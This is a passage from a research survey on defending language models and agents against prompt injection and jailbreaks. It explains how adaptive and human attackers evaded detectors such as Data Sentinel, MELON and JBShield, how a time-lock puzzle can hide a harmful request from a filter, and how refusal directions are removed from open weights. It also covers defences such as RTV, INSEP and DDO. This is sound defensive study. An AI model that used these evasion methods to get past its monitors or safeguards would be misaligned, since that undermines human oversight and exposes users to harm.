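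They attribute the classifiers' failure to a weakness that all neural networks share, and report that combining several guardrails did not stop the attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that a combination could still help if its parts detect attacks in quite different ways, because one text would then have to evade all of them. Each added gate shrinks $B$, and the attacker can evade the combination only if $B$ still contains some of $A$. But four classifiers of similar design will tend to miss similar texts.

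### Checks that relied on secrecy

Data Sentinel passes data as safe if a second model can still repeat a secret key after reading it. Its developers had reported almost no missed attacks, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case they tried. The main model carried out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model, while the detector continued to repeat its key. In the example they give, the injected text redefined the terms of the model's task instead of telling the model to abandon it, so the text contained little that would divert the detector.

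The attacking model did badly against Data Sentinel at first. Midway through training, it found a few inputs that partly worked and then quickly improved on them. A developer who stopped the test early would have concluded that the defence was effective.

MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request, and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases even when the attacker didn't know MELON was in use, because it had by chance found injections that made the model act only in the original run. When the attacker knew the design and could search for such injections deliberately, the success rate rose to 95%. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, but attackers can learn the design from the paper that describes MELON.

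### Human attackers

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges built from AgentDojo. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they did not know which defences, if any, were in place. They broke every challenge. Their successful injections included 69 against MELON, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 265 against Spotlighting.

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the automated search on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, using up to 800 queries per scenario, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the humans, since up to about 500 people could try a scenario but the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A developer who tests a gate with one automated attacker or one hired expert can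 therefore expect to miss weaknesses that a crowd would find.

The share of individual submissions that succeeded gives a very different impression. With MELON in front of Gemini-2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, that share fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, which looks like a strong defence, but at least one attacker still got through. With PromptGuard in front of Gemini-2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter is unlikely to make a model easier to attack, so the rise probably reflects differences in who attempted each challenge and how often. Some participants were skilled, and others may have submitted the same attack repeatedly.

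### How far these results reach

The study shows that attackers can break each of the defences. It does not rank them, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure and used different attackers on different defences. The AgentDojo results are easier to compare because they come from the same search on largely the same cases. But results vary a good deal between runs of the search, so a gap of a few points means little.

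The attackers also had advantages that many real attackers lack. They had ample computing power, and in the search against the text classifiers, they saw the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually sees neither. This difference matters less for a detector such as PromptGuard, which anyone can download and query on their own computer. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) considers repeated access a realistic assumption because many detectors stay fixed while outsiders query them.

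In an earlier study from 2025, Zhan and colleagues adapted attacks to eight defences against indirect injection and succeeded more than half the time against each one, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching*. New work still often omits tests with adaptive attackers. For example, *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, excludes them from its scope and uses attackers who draw from a fixed set of strategies and get no feedback.

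### Why repetition matters

Even a gate that rarely fails gives poor protection against an attacker who can keep trying, as the earlier example of 100 attempts showed. If each attempt gets past a gate with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts gets past is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a gate fails once in 100 attempts, an attacker who makes 250 attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{250}$, or about 92%, chance of succeeding at least once. If the gate fails once in 1,000 attempts, the chance is still 22%. To keep it below 5%, the gate would have to fail no more than about once in 4,900 attempts. Few evaluations include enough attacks to measure a failure rate that low.

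Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. A text classifier gives the same result for the same text, so resending a failed email achieves nothing, but an email that passes once will pass again, including with other people's assistants that use the same classifier. An attacker who gets feedback should also do better on later attempts. However, a single search can stop improving. Nasr and colleagues found that theirs usually did so after 100 to 200 queries, and they suspect that several parallel searches would use a large budget better than one long search.

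*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against a persistent attacker, a language-model agent that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to make a chatbot reveal embedded secrets. Across nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with only their default safety settings, revealed all their secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer.

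One defence in that study held up. It used ordinary application code to check everything the model was about to send to the user, and none of 15,000 attacks got past it. This check is a narrow kind of gate, because it looks for harm in the output instead of an attack in the input. It suits protecting secrets, where the developer knows in advance what must not appear, but the developer of an email assistant has no list of forbidden outputs to check against.

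*The Model Knows Better* (2026) describes a gate that was less effective against an attacker who could learn from repeated attempts, but still helped. The gate protects groups of models that work together on medical cases by checking interpretations of a case against the observations. Attacks written with knowledge of the defence reached their target in 19–52% of cases without the defence and 3–14% with it. A different attacker, who did not know about the defence and saw only the system's final answers, succeeded in 54–84% of cases without the defence and 27–35% with it. Here, being able to try again helped the attacker more than knowing the design. The defence still prevented about half or more of the successful attacks, but a system that gives the attacker's answer in a third of medical cases is not safe to use.

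### Stronger models, stronger attackers

The models behind the gates have improved since 2025. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed injections had stopped working on the leading models by the middle of that year. Injections written for a later public contest, the GraySwan Arena, succeed less than 1% of the time when replayed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Because replayed attacks are static, these figures don't measure how well new attacks would work.

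Kurakin and colleagues therefore built a new attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes as they work, and gave it 100 scenarios. Its goals were mostly harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. A model that has accepted an attacker's instruction might still refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft. A harmless goal removes that reason to refuse, so the test measures whether the model obeys the wrong person. In its strongest configurations, the attacker succeeded against even the most robust models, and every model's resistance fell considerably as the attacker became more capable.

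They tested the Gemini models without the external protections that Google normally adds, so the study doesn't show how well a gate would have worked. But it is relevant to how long a gate's test results stay valid. If better models also make better attackers, an unchanged gate that passes an adaptive test this year may fail the same test next year. Such tests are also hard to repeat, because most researchers withhold their attackers for fear of misuse, and the one open attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could run had little success even against an older generation of models.

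### Gates that read activations

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can often disguise a model's activations so that a monitor classifies them as harmless while the model still misbehaves. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attackers with full knowledge drove the detection rates of existing jailbreak detectors close to zero, and that harmless prompts that sounded malicious set off false alarms.

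Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, followed one such gate through a cycle of breaking and rebuilding. JBShield looks for two signals in the model's activations. One signal separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other separates jailbreaks from harmful prompts that make no attempt at disguise. The gate flags a prompt as a jailbreak only if both signals pass their thresholds:

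$$\text{flag} = (s_{\text{toxic}} \ge T_{\text{toxic}})\ \text{and}\ (s_{\text{jailbreak}} \ge T_{\text{jailbreak}})$$

Requiring both signals to fire reduces false alarms. If each signal wrongly fired on 10% of harmless prompts, independently of the other, both would fire on only 1%. But an attacker then has to suppress only one of them. If both thresholds are 0.5, a jailbreak that scores 0.8 and 0.7 is caught, while one that scores 0.3 and 0.9 gets through, even though its second score is higher.

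JBShield's developers had reported a 0% success rate for attacks adapted to it on Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar first tried an attack that only weakened the model's refusal, and the gate caught nearly all of the prompts. They then designed an attack that also accounted for the gate. The jailbreak signal fired on all of the new prompts, but the toxic signal fired on almost none, so the gate let them pass. In the attack's most successful setting, it yielded usable prompts for 88 of 100 harmful requests, and 47 of those 88 prompts (53.4%) both evaded the gate and produced a harmful answer.

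JBShield also has a second part that steers the activations when either signal fires, which reduced the figure to 30.7%. The success rate against the detector stayed between 43.6% and 64.1% even after the gate was recalibrated with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt, which suggests that the fault lay in the design and not in a badly chosen threshold.

### The rebuilt gate

Derya and Sunar noticed that their attack prompts looked unlike either harmless prompts or plainly harmful ones when measured at several layers. They built a new gate on this observation, Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It measures how closely the activations line up with the refusal direction at three layers and at the last five tokens of the prompt. The resulting 15 numbers form a fingerprint $f$. RTV then calculates how far the fingerprint lies from the average harmless prompt and from the average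 harmful one, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average fingerprint of one group, and $\Sigma$ describes how much its numbers vary and how they vary together. If the smaller of the two distances is too large, the gate flags the prompt. The gate lets a plainly harmful prompt through because it resembles the harmful group, and leaves the model to refuse it as usual.

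The distance takes account of how the numbers in a fingerprint vary together. Suppose a fingerprint has two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The fingerprint (1, 1) is then at a distance of about 1.0, while (1, −1) is at about 4.5. The second distance is larger because that combination is unusual, even though each number is ordinary on its own. An attacker who adjusts the activations at one layer may produce this kind of mismatch with another layer.

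RTV caught all 164 prompts that Derya and Sunar had made against JBShield when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, and 81% of them when it was set to flag 1%. These prompts were a static attack on RTV, so the researchers next attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. The best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and took about 13 times as many steps on average.

This is much better than JBShield's result, but how much better depends on whether the attacks were given enough steps. Derya and Sunar stopped each attack at 600 steps, and most of the attacks on RTV reached or came near that limit. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, needing 13 times as much effort is no obstacle if the first attack took little. Derya and Sunar argue that allowing more steps might not help, because the attacks that succeeded needed far fewer than the average. Nobody without a stake in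 RTV has tested this yet.

The paper attributes RTV's resistance to the attacker having conflicting aims. Weakening refusal supposedly moves the activations away from the refusal direction, while resembling a harmless prompt requires the opposite. This explanation does not fit the paper's own definitions. The paper defines the refusal direction as the average for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones, so harmful prompts should on average lie further along it, but the reported measurements show the reverse. If the sign is simply flipped, moving away from refusal also means moving towards harmless prompts, and the two aims agree at that layer. The difficulty of controlling several layers at once may still explain the 7%. Until the reason is known, it is hard to predict whether RTV would resist a different attack equally well.

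An attacker may not need to adapt to RTV. It detected only 58% of jailbreaks made by PAIR, an older method that produces fluent, natural prompts, and 72% of those made by AutoDAN. JBShield detected 77% and 97%, respectively, helped by examples of each kind of attack, which RTV does not use. All of these results come from one small model, Llama-3-8B.

### A gate on a different kind of model

Nearly all the gates in this literature protect transformers, which use attention to carry information between tokens. State-space models have no attention mechanism and instead keep a running summary that they update with each token. Bosco and Srinivasan (September 2026) tested probe-gated steering on one such model, Falcon-Mamba-7B, in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. The probe reads the prompt once, and any steering then lasts for the whole reply.

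The gate still worked when the attacker optimised prompts against it. The probe fired on all 100 prompts, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 15% without the gate. The same kind of attack weakened the detector on a transformer. Bosco and Srinivasan report that attack success rose from 3.7% to 15.3%, apparently in the transformer tests, when the attacker optimised against the detector as well as the steering.

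The adaptive attack succeeded only 15% of the time even with no gate, so it was too weak to show that state-space models are easier to protect. Static jailbreaks did better against the same gate. A known role-playing method succeeded on 30% of prompts and a fictional framing on 16.5%. In many role-playing cases the model began with a refusal and then went on to answer, so the steering failed even though the probe had detected the attack. An adaptive attacker can always use the best static attack, so the true adaptive success rate against this gate is at least 30%.

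The steering also added no protection beyond what the probe provided. In a direct comparison, a simple rule that returned a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fired did just as well. The system's security therefore depends on the probe, and probes of this design do not always work. On RWKV-6, a recurrent model that also works without attention, the probe fired on every harmful prompt. When Bosco and Srinivasan wrapped those prompts in a widely known jailbreak, which had not been adapted to the probe, the probe fired on none of them.

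Despite the probe's perfect score on Falcon-Mamba, an attacker who keeps trying might still get through. A probe that misses 1% of adapted prompts would catch 100 in a row about 37% of the time, but it would probably miss at least one in 250 independent attempts.

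## Whether there is always something to recognise

Adaptive attackers may succeed because the gates are poorly built, in which case better training data or a larger classifier should eventually stop most attacks. Or some attacks may have no feature that a gate could recognise, in which case improving the gates would not stop those attacks.

Detectors miss some injections because they were poorly built. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen text detectors on static injections, setting each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a collection of attacked emails, tables and code answers, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA. Horizon-Labs, a newer detector, caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in a simulation of customer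 service. It was trained on text resembling the output of an agent's tools, and Liu found no overlap between its training sources and the tests.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a harmlessly worded instruction placed inside a document. Three detectors scored it 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003 out of 1. Two of them, both versions of PromptGuard, respond mainly to harmful content, so they missed an instruction that was plainly there, but a developer can fix faults like these.

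How far such repairs can go depends on how much attacks differ from ordinary text. Let $P$ be the distribution of attack texts and $Q$ the distribution of ordinary ones. For any gate, the share of attacks it catches, $d$, and its false positive rate, $f$, satisfy

$$d \le f + \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of texts. Suppose 90% of attacks and 2% of ordinary emails contain an instruction, and they are otherwise alike. A gate that flags every instruction then catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 2%. If attackers use instructions as rarely as everyone else, the distance drops to zero, and a gate that flags 2% of ordinary emails will catch 2% of attacks.

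A gate can therefore fail even if its builders made no mistakes. The distance may be close to zero, or it may be large but take too much computation to detect.

### Time-lock puzzles

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about differences that take too much computation to detect. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle takes very little computation to create, and it hides a message that anyone can read, but only after a fixed amount of computation.

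In the original design, the sender picks two large secret prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, and publishes their product $n$ and another number $r$. The solution is

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. To find it, the solver squares $r$, keeps the remainder, squares that, and continues for $t$ rounds. Each round needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers finish no sooner than one. The sender has a shortcut. Anyone who knows $p$ and $q$ can replace the huge exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

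For example, let $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, so that $n = 77$. The solver starts with 2, squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 16. The sender divides $2^{10} = 1024$ by $6 \times 10 = 60$, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates $2^4 = 16$ directly. With realistic primes and a large enough $t$, the sender can make the squaring take as long as they like. The sender then encrypts a message with the solution as the key. Nobody has proved that outsiders have no shortcut, but decades of work in cryptography support the assumption.

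### The theorem and its proof

Ball and colleagues consider a filter that checks each prompt before it reaches an untrusted model, and either rejects the prompt or passes it on. The filter's builders may query the model as often as they like, but the filter has no access to the model's weights. The filter must accept nearly all ordinary prompts and run much faster than the model. They justify the speed requirement by arguing that a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter instead.

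The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. For any sufficiently varied source of ordinary prompts, there is then a model and a second source of prompts that make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these prompts from the ordinary ones.

In the proof, an adversarial program hides the harmful request in a prompt's choice of words. A program that writes ordinary prompts picks each word partly at random. If "begin" and "start" are equally likely, for example, it in effect flips a coin. The adversarial program replaces the coin flips with the bits of a time-lock puzzle and an encrypted request. Those bits look random, so the finished prompt reads like any other. Ball and colleagues construct the model to work out which flips would have produced the words, recover the puzzle, solve it and carry out the request. The filter could recover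 the same bits, but it has too little time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the bits look like ordinary coin flips.

The total variation distance here is close to its maximum of 1, because a filter with enough time could solve the puzzle too. The attack is therefore detectable in principle, but the filter doesn't have enough time to detect it. Ordinary testing would probably not expose the model, since it behaves exactly like a normal one on almost all ordinary prompts.

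### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that any model in use is like this. An ordinary chatbot that received one of these prompts would just answer its visible text. Ball and colleagues concede that their model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses which once looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The closest counterpart today is probably a jailbreak written in a cipher that the main model can decode but a small classifier can't.

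The main theorem also does not cover filters with as much computation as the model. Two further theorems do, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing an encryption key. Such a model would be a more serious problem for its developer than a weak gate. The formal version of the main theorem is also narrower than the informal one, because it covers only very short hidden requests.

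The result therefore shows that no low-compute filter outside the model can be safe for every model that someone might build. Whether a good filter is possible for a particular existing model remains an open question, and the many successful attacks on real gates did not need cryptography.

### False statements in ordinary documents

Some attacks may be hard to recognise because they differ very little from honest text. For example, a user might ask an assistant to pay a bill that arrived by email. The email gives the amount due as $480, but the user owes $48. The email doesn't need to include an instruction, because the user has already told the assistant to pay. A classifier has no basis for flagging "The amount due is $480", since many honest bills contain the same kind of sentence.

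Strictly speaking, this is not a prompt injection, because the model treats the figure as information. In *MetaPI*, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish injection from data manipulation by what the owner of a text is entitled to claim or decide. A biller may set the amount on its own bill, so they class a false figure there as ordinary data manipulation. If an unrelated email changes the amount, they class the email as an injection, because its sender has no authority over the bill.

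They apply the same rule to job applications. Candidates may describe themselves in a CV as security experts, even falsely, but may not state there that the personnel department has approved the hire. That statement counts as an injection even though it contains no instruction. A gate that receives only the sentence cannot apply this rule, because the rule depends on who wrote the sentence.

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well detectors find such text. They collected 991 malicious passages from attacks on web-browsing agents, and two people checked each passage for explicit instructions. The 390 passages without explicit instructions came from two attacks. One alters a product picture so that the software describing it produces a misleading caption. The other adds elements to a web page that lead the agent to enter the user's personal details. The table shows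 the share of passages that each of three detectors caught.

| Detector | Captions with instructions | Captions without | Page text with instructions | Page text without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 40.4% | 0% | 91.9% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | 12.8% | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Data Sentinel | 9.6% | 0% | 98.4% | 0% |

Two other detectors caught nothing in any of these groups. The benchmark scores single passages without running the agent, so some of the missed captions may come from attacks that would have failed anyway. Attacks that contain an instruction can also go undetected. The same detectors caught at most 1% of malicious pop-ups, where other text surrounded the instruction.

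A smaller test in the same study isolates the effect better. Liu and colleagues rewrote one attack's comments by hand, removing the explicit instructions but keeping the intent. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70% to 36%, although the study's main results give the rate before rewriting as 61%. PromptArmor still caught some of the rewritten comments, so removing the instructions did not remove every sign of an attack.

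Models themselves are also more vulnerable to an attack whose goal is close to the user's own. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant writing an announcement for a workshop at 10 a.m. An attacker could try to make it abandon the announcement, or just change the time to 11. With three attempts per case, attacks with fixed, unrelated goals succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections, in 3.2% of cases, while attacks seeking a wrong answer succeeded in 36.7%. The wrong-answer attacks still used instructions, so they fall between an open hijacking and a false figure planted without any instruction.

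*SecInfer* (2025) describes a defence that uses a judge model to choose among replies. When the user and the attacker both wanted a sentiment classification and differed only over the result, the defence reduced attack success from 90% to 79%. The attacker's answer was still a valid kind of answer to the user's question, so the judge had little basis for rejecting it. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) conclude that injection can become disinformation when the attacker's task matches the user's, and that many existing defences then stop working.

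### Giving the gate more to read

Most of these detectors read only the untrusted text, but a gate could also read the user's request, the model's internal response or the action the model proposes.

The user's request should help with the unrelated email, because it tells the gate which document the user meant. *AlignSentinel* (2026) uses the model's attention between the tool's output and the user's prompt to sort text into three classes: instructions that conflict with the user's task, instructions that agree with it, and text without instructions. False figures belong in the last class, as do accurate ones.

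Liu's comparison of fifteen detectors also included two general-purpose models that received the user's request and judged whether a tool's output was trying to make the assistant do something else. They caught 54–78% of injections in the two agent tests, fewer than the best detector that read only the text. One of them caught 1% of the BIPIA attacks that alter how the assistant answers the user's own question. Liu acknowledges that this may be partly because the judges were asked about actions. Knowing the request also doesn't help a fast filter against the hidden puzzles in Ball and colleagues' theorem, because the filter still doesn't have time to solve them.

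A gate inside the model escapes that theorem. The constructed model has to decode the harmful request before obeying it, so a gate with access to its internal states could look for the decoded version. A gate that decides while the model is still reading the prompt might run too early, before the decoding is finished. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters outside the model, which leaves open whether internal ones would work. The prospects are poorer against false figures. In attacks that change a value in a legitimate tool call, Russinovich could read the model's decision from its activations only as the model wrote the value, not while it read the untrusted text.

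The third option is to judge the agent's action. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that attacks are easier to classify once the agent has called a tool. Of the sampled errors in predicting which attacks would fully succeed, 44% were missed attacks, many of which looked like ordinary meeting confirmations.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a judge model on the outputs of a small language model. In one test, the output showed whether an injection had succeeded, and the judge ranked a successful attack above a failed one 98.8% of the time. Another test used a game in which the model should grant access only to a player who enters the right code. The judge gave the typical successful attack in this game a probability of 0.40, below its threshold of 0.5, because "access granted" is wrong only if the player did not have the code. When the judge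 could also read what the player had typed, it classified far more cases correctly at that threshold, but its ranking got slightly worse because the attacker's text also influenced the judge.

Ball and colleagues separately prove a theorem about output filters that holds even when the filter runs longer than the model. It also requires a constructed measure of harm that depends on solving a puzzle hidden in the output. They accept that a filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to see. The theorem therefore doesn't affect a check for payments to an unknown account, whatever text led to the payment.

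Paying the wrong amount to the right company is harder to catch. *AgentWatcher* (2026) treats a response as a sign of injection if it fails to answer the user's task or performs additional tasks, and paying the biller the wrong amount of $480 does neither.

Giving the gate more to read can't fully solve this problem, because the model computes its activations and its proposed action from the request and the text. If an honest supplier and a forger send the same words to a user who makes the same request, the gate reads the same thing in both cases, apart from random variation, so it must treat them alike. The model may use general knowledge to spot an absurd amount, but a careful forger will choose a plausible one.

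To tell the two cases apart, the system needs a fact from elsewhere, such as the original purchase order or a record of who supplied the figure. A record of the source could show that the amount came from a stranger's email, but not that a biller had lied on its own bill. A human clerk with the same documents would probably pay that bill too.

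## When the attacker holds the weights

The gates described so far run on a machine the defender controls, so an attacker who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the gates. This applies to conditional steering as well as text classifiers, because the steering is extra code and not part of the weights.

A released model is also hard to repair, because nobody can update or recall every copy that people have already downloaded. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) cites an audit that found more than 8,600 public models with altered safeguards and tens of millions of downloads. Someone who wants such a model may be able to download one instead of altering a model themselves.

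The safeguard therefore has to be in the weights, as refusal already is. To decline harmful requests, a model must first recognise them itself. An attacker who downloads the weights can't leave this recognition step out, but can try to find it and disable it.

### One direction or several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations. An attacker who estimates this direction as a difference in means and removes it often gets a model that answers harmful requests and otherwise works much as before. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, removing the direction raised the share of harmful prompts that the model answered from 3.8% to 85.1%. The edit adds no knowledge, so these answers rely on what the model learned in training.

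This attack takes little compute because it needs no retraining. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that direction removal and prefilling raised attack success from below 10% to between 16% and 96% on models whose defences were built to resist harmful retraining.

Later work suggests that refusal uses more than one direction. In 2025, Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions that each control refusal, according to a summary by Brugere and colleagues. In 2026, Joad and colleagues found different directions for different kinds of refusal, but steering along any of them had nearly the same effect. Those directions may affect how a model refuses more than whether it does. The number of directions matters to defenders because an attack that removes several has already broken a defence that survived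 the removal of one.

### Making harmful and harmless prompts overlap

An estimated direction is useful to the attacker only if harmful and harmless prompts differ along it. INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues developed at J.P. Morgan, trains the model to make this difference as small as possible. The quantity it reduces is

$$d = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \mathrm{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

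where $p$ is a prompt's position along the estimated direction and the bars denote averages.

Suppose each prompt is a point in the plane. The harmless prompts form a round cloud centred at (0, 0), and the harmful ones form another centred at (4, 0). Both have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so $d = 4^2/(1+1) = 8$. The line between the centres is horizontal, so the attacker removes the horizontal coordinate. Both clouds then fall on the same stretch of the vertical axis, and the rest of the model can't distinguish them.

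Now suppose that training has turned the harmful cloud into a ring of radius 5 around the harmless one. The two centres coincide, so $d$ is zero, and any direction the attacker estimates is due to sampling noise. Whichever single direction the attacker removes, about 74% of the harmful points still land more than 2 units from the centre, while about 95% of the harmless points land within 2 units, so the model can still distinguish most of them. Other arrangements also have this property, and INSEP doesn't necessarily produce a ring.

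Shrinking both clouds together would not reduce $d$, because the gap and the spread would shrink in proportion. But the model could reduce $d$ by no longer distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, and then it would have no basis for refusing. The training objective therefore has three more terms, which reward the model for keeping the original model's refusals, keeping its answers to harmless prompts, and refusing even when a reply already begins cooperatively.

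In each round of training, the method picks the harmful and harmless prompts that are currently easiest to separate, re-estimates the direction, and adjusts a small set of added weights to bring the two groups together. The developer would have to merge these weights into the model before release, since an attacker could otherwise leave them out.

On Llama-3.2-1B, training reduced the gap between the two averages from 2.13 to 0.09 and increased the spread from 0.39 to 1.33. Along the estimated direction, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 48.8% of the time, about the same as chance. A linear classifier using a different direction still ranked such pairs correctly 99.9% of the time.

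Brugere and colleagues tested whether removing that other direction would help an attacker. The harm score was only 0.036, compared with 0.395 when they did the same to the undefended model. This score comes from a classifier that rates how far a reply complies with a harmful request, from 0 to 1. They conclude that the direction reflects what a prompt is about and not the decision to refuse. If so, recognising harmful prompts from the activations is easier than finding the part of the model that acts on them.

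### How well INSEP held up

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP on eight models from six families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average harm score under each of five attacks.

| Attack | Undefended | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the estimated direction | 0.455 | 0.080 |
| A variant of the same edit | 0.462 | 0.104 |
| Removing several directions | 0.418 | 0.113 |
| Automated search for the best edit | 0.820 | 0.081 |
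| Prefilling | 0.339 | 0.036 |

The automated search did the most damage to the undefended models but had little success against INSEP, probably because it searches among edits built on the same estimate. The attack that removes several directions did the most damage to INSEP, whose training doesn't directly address it.

A low harm score can also come from a broken model. One rival defence brought the score on Llama-3.2-1B down to 0.003, but the model then refused about 87% of harmless test questions. Brugere and colleagues therefore combined safety and usefulness in one score:

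$$\text{score} = (1-H)\times B\times C$$

Here $H$ is the average harm score. $B$ is the lowest of three shares: replies that are coherent, replies that address the question, and harmless prompts that the model doesn't refuse. $C$ is the share of the original MMLU exam score that the model keeps. With INSEP, Qwen2.5-7B had $H = 0.075$, $B = 0.936$ and $C = 1$, so its score was (1 − 0.075) × 0.936 × 1, or about 0.87.

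INSEP scored an average of 0.80 over the eight models, compared with 0.56 for the best of six other defences and 0.47 for the undefended models. If the attacker picks the most harmful attack on each model, the scores fall to 0.74, 0.40 and 0.17.

The defense interfered little with ordinary use on most models. The main exception was Phi-4, which answered only 78% of harmless questions that sound alarming when defended, while every undefended model answered about 90% or more.

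This result depended on the terms that preserve behaviour. Without the term for harmless answers, Qwen2.5-7B kept its low harm scores but gave a direct answer only 58% of the time. Removing the separability term raised its harm score under the basic attack from 0.05 to 0.38.

The attackers in these tests estimated the direction on the defended model and chose their strongest settings. One attacker used prompts from a source that was not in INSEP's training data and reached a harm score of only 0.033 on Llama-3.2-1B. Another looked for the direction at more places in the prompt and reached a worst-case score of 0.328. Training INSEP to cover those places reduced that score to 0.133.

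However, Brugere and colleagues did not test INSEP against an attack designed specifically for it, such as one that keeps adjusting the direction on the defended model until refusal weakens. That attack would not depend on the difference in means that INSEP suppresses. By the standard that Nasr and colleagues apply to gates, testing against an attack designed for the defense matters most.

### Planting a false direction

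Decoy Direction Optimization, or DDO, leaves the refusal signal where it is and adds a larger, harmless signal for the attacker to find instead. Muhamed and colleagues published it in September 2026. Their method takes over a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. Each of these neurons measures how far the activations lie along the refusal direction and then adds

$$\delta = s\,\beta a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

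to the residual stream. Here $a$ is the position along the refusal direction, $u$ is a decoy direction at right angles to it, and $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If $s$ and $\beta$ are both 1, a prompt at $a = 4$ gets a push of 15.7, while a prompt at $a = -4$ gets only 0.3.

The decoy neurons therefore act like a recognition gate inside the weights. They respond mainly to prompts the model already represents as harmful, but they add a distraction for the attacker rather than a refusal.

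In the same two-cloud example, the harmless centre is at (0, 0) and the refusal signal moves harmful prompts 4 units to the right. Earlier in the model, DDO adds a decoy that moves harmful prompts up 12 units. An attacker who compares the clouds after both signals have entered finds a difference of (4, 12), which is mostly vertical.

But the attacker edits the whole model, which removes the decoy before the refusal signal arrives. The harmful centre then reaches the later layers at (4, 0) instead of (4, 12). Removing the direction of (4, 12) from it gives (3.6, −1.2), which leaves 90% of the refusal signal.

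Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how closely the attacker's direction can match the true one. When the attacker removes a single direction, the overlap, which is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones, satisfies

$$\text{overlap} \le \frac{\rho_R}{\sigma_1-\rho}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the strength of the decoy, $\rho$ is the size of everything else in the measured difference, and $\rho_R$ is the part of that remainder that belongs to refusal. In the example, the limit is 4/(12 − 4) = 0.5 and the actual overlap is 0.32. The theorem does not guarantee that the model will keep refusing, because even a small overlap could matter. It also applies to only one measurement, and an attacker can measure again.

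In the example, measuring again after the edits have removed the decoy helps because the difference between the clouds is then (3.6, −1.2), which lies mostly along the true refusal direction.

To choose the decoy directions, Muhamed and colleagues simulate the attack on the defended model and adjust the decoys until the attack changes the model's output as little as possible. They also optimize the decoys to preserve refusals and answers to harmless prompts. The method uses 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and each run takes about two minutes on one graphics processor, though a developer needs several runs to find good settings. The simulation is necessary because, with decoys in random directions, the attack on Llama-3-8B still succeeded on 72.3% of harmful prompts.

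### Attackers who measure again

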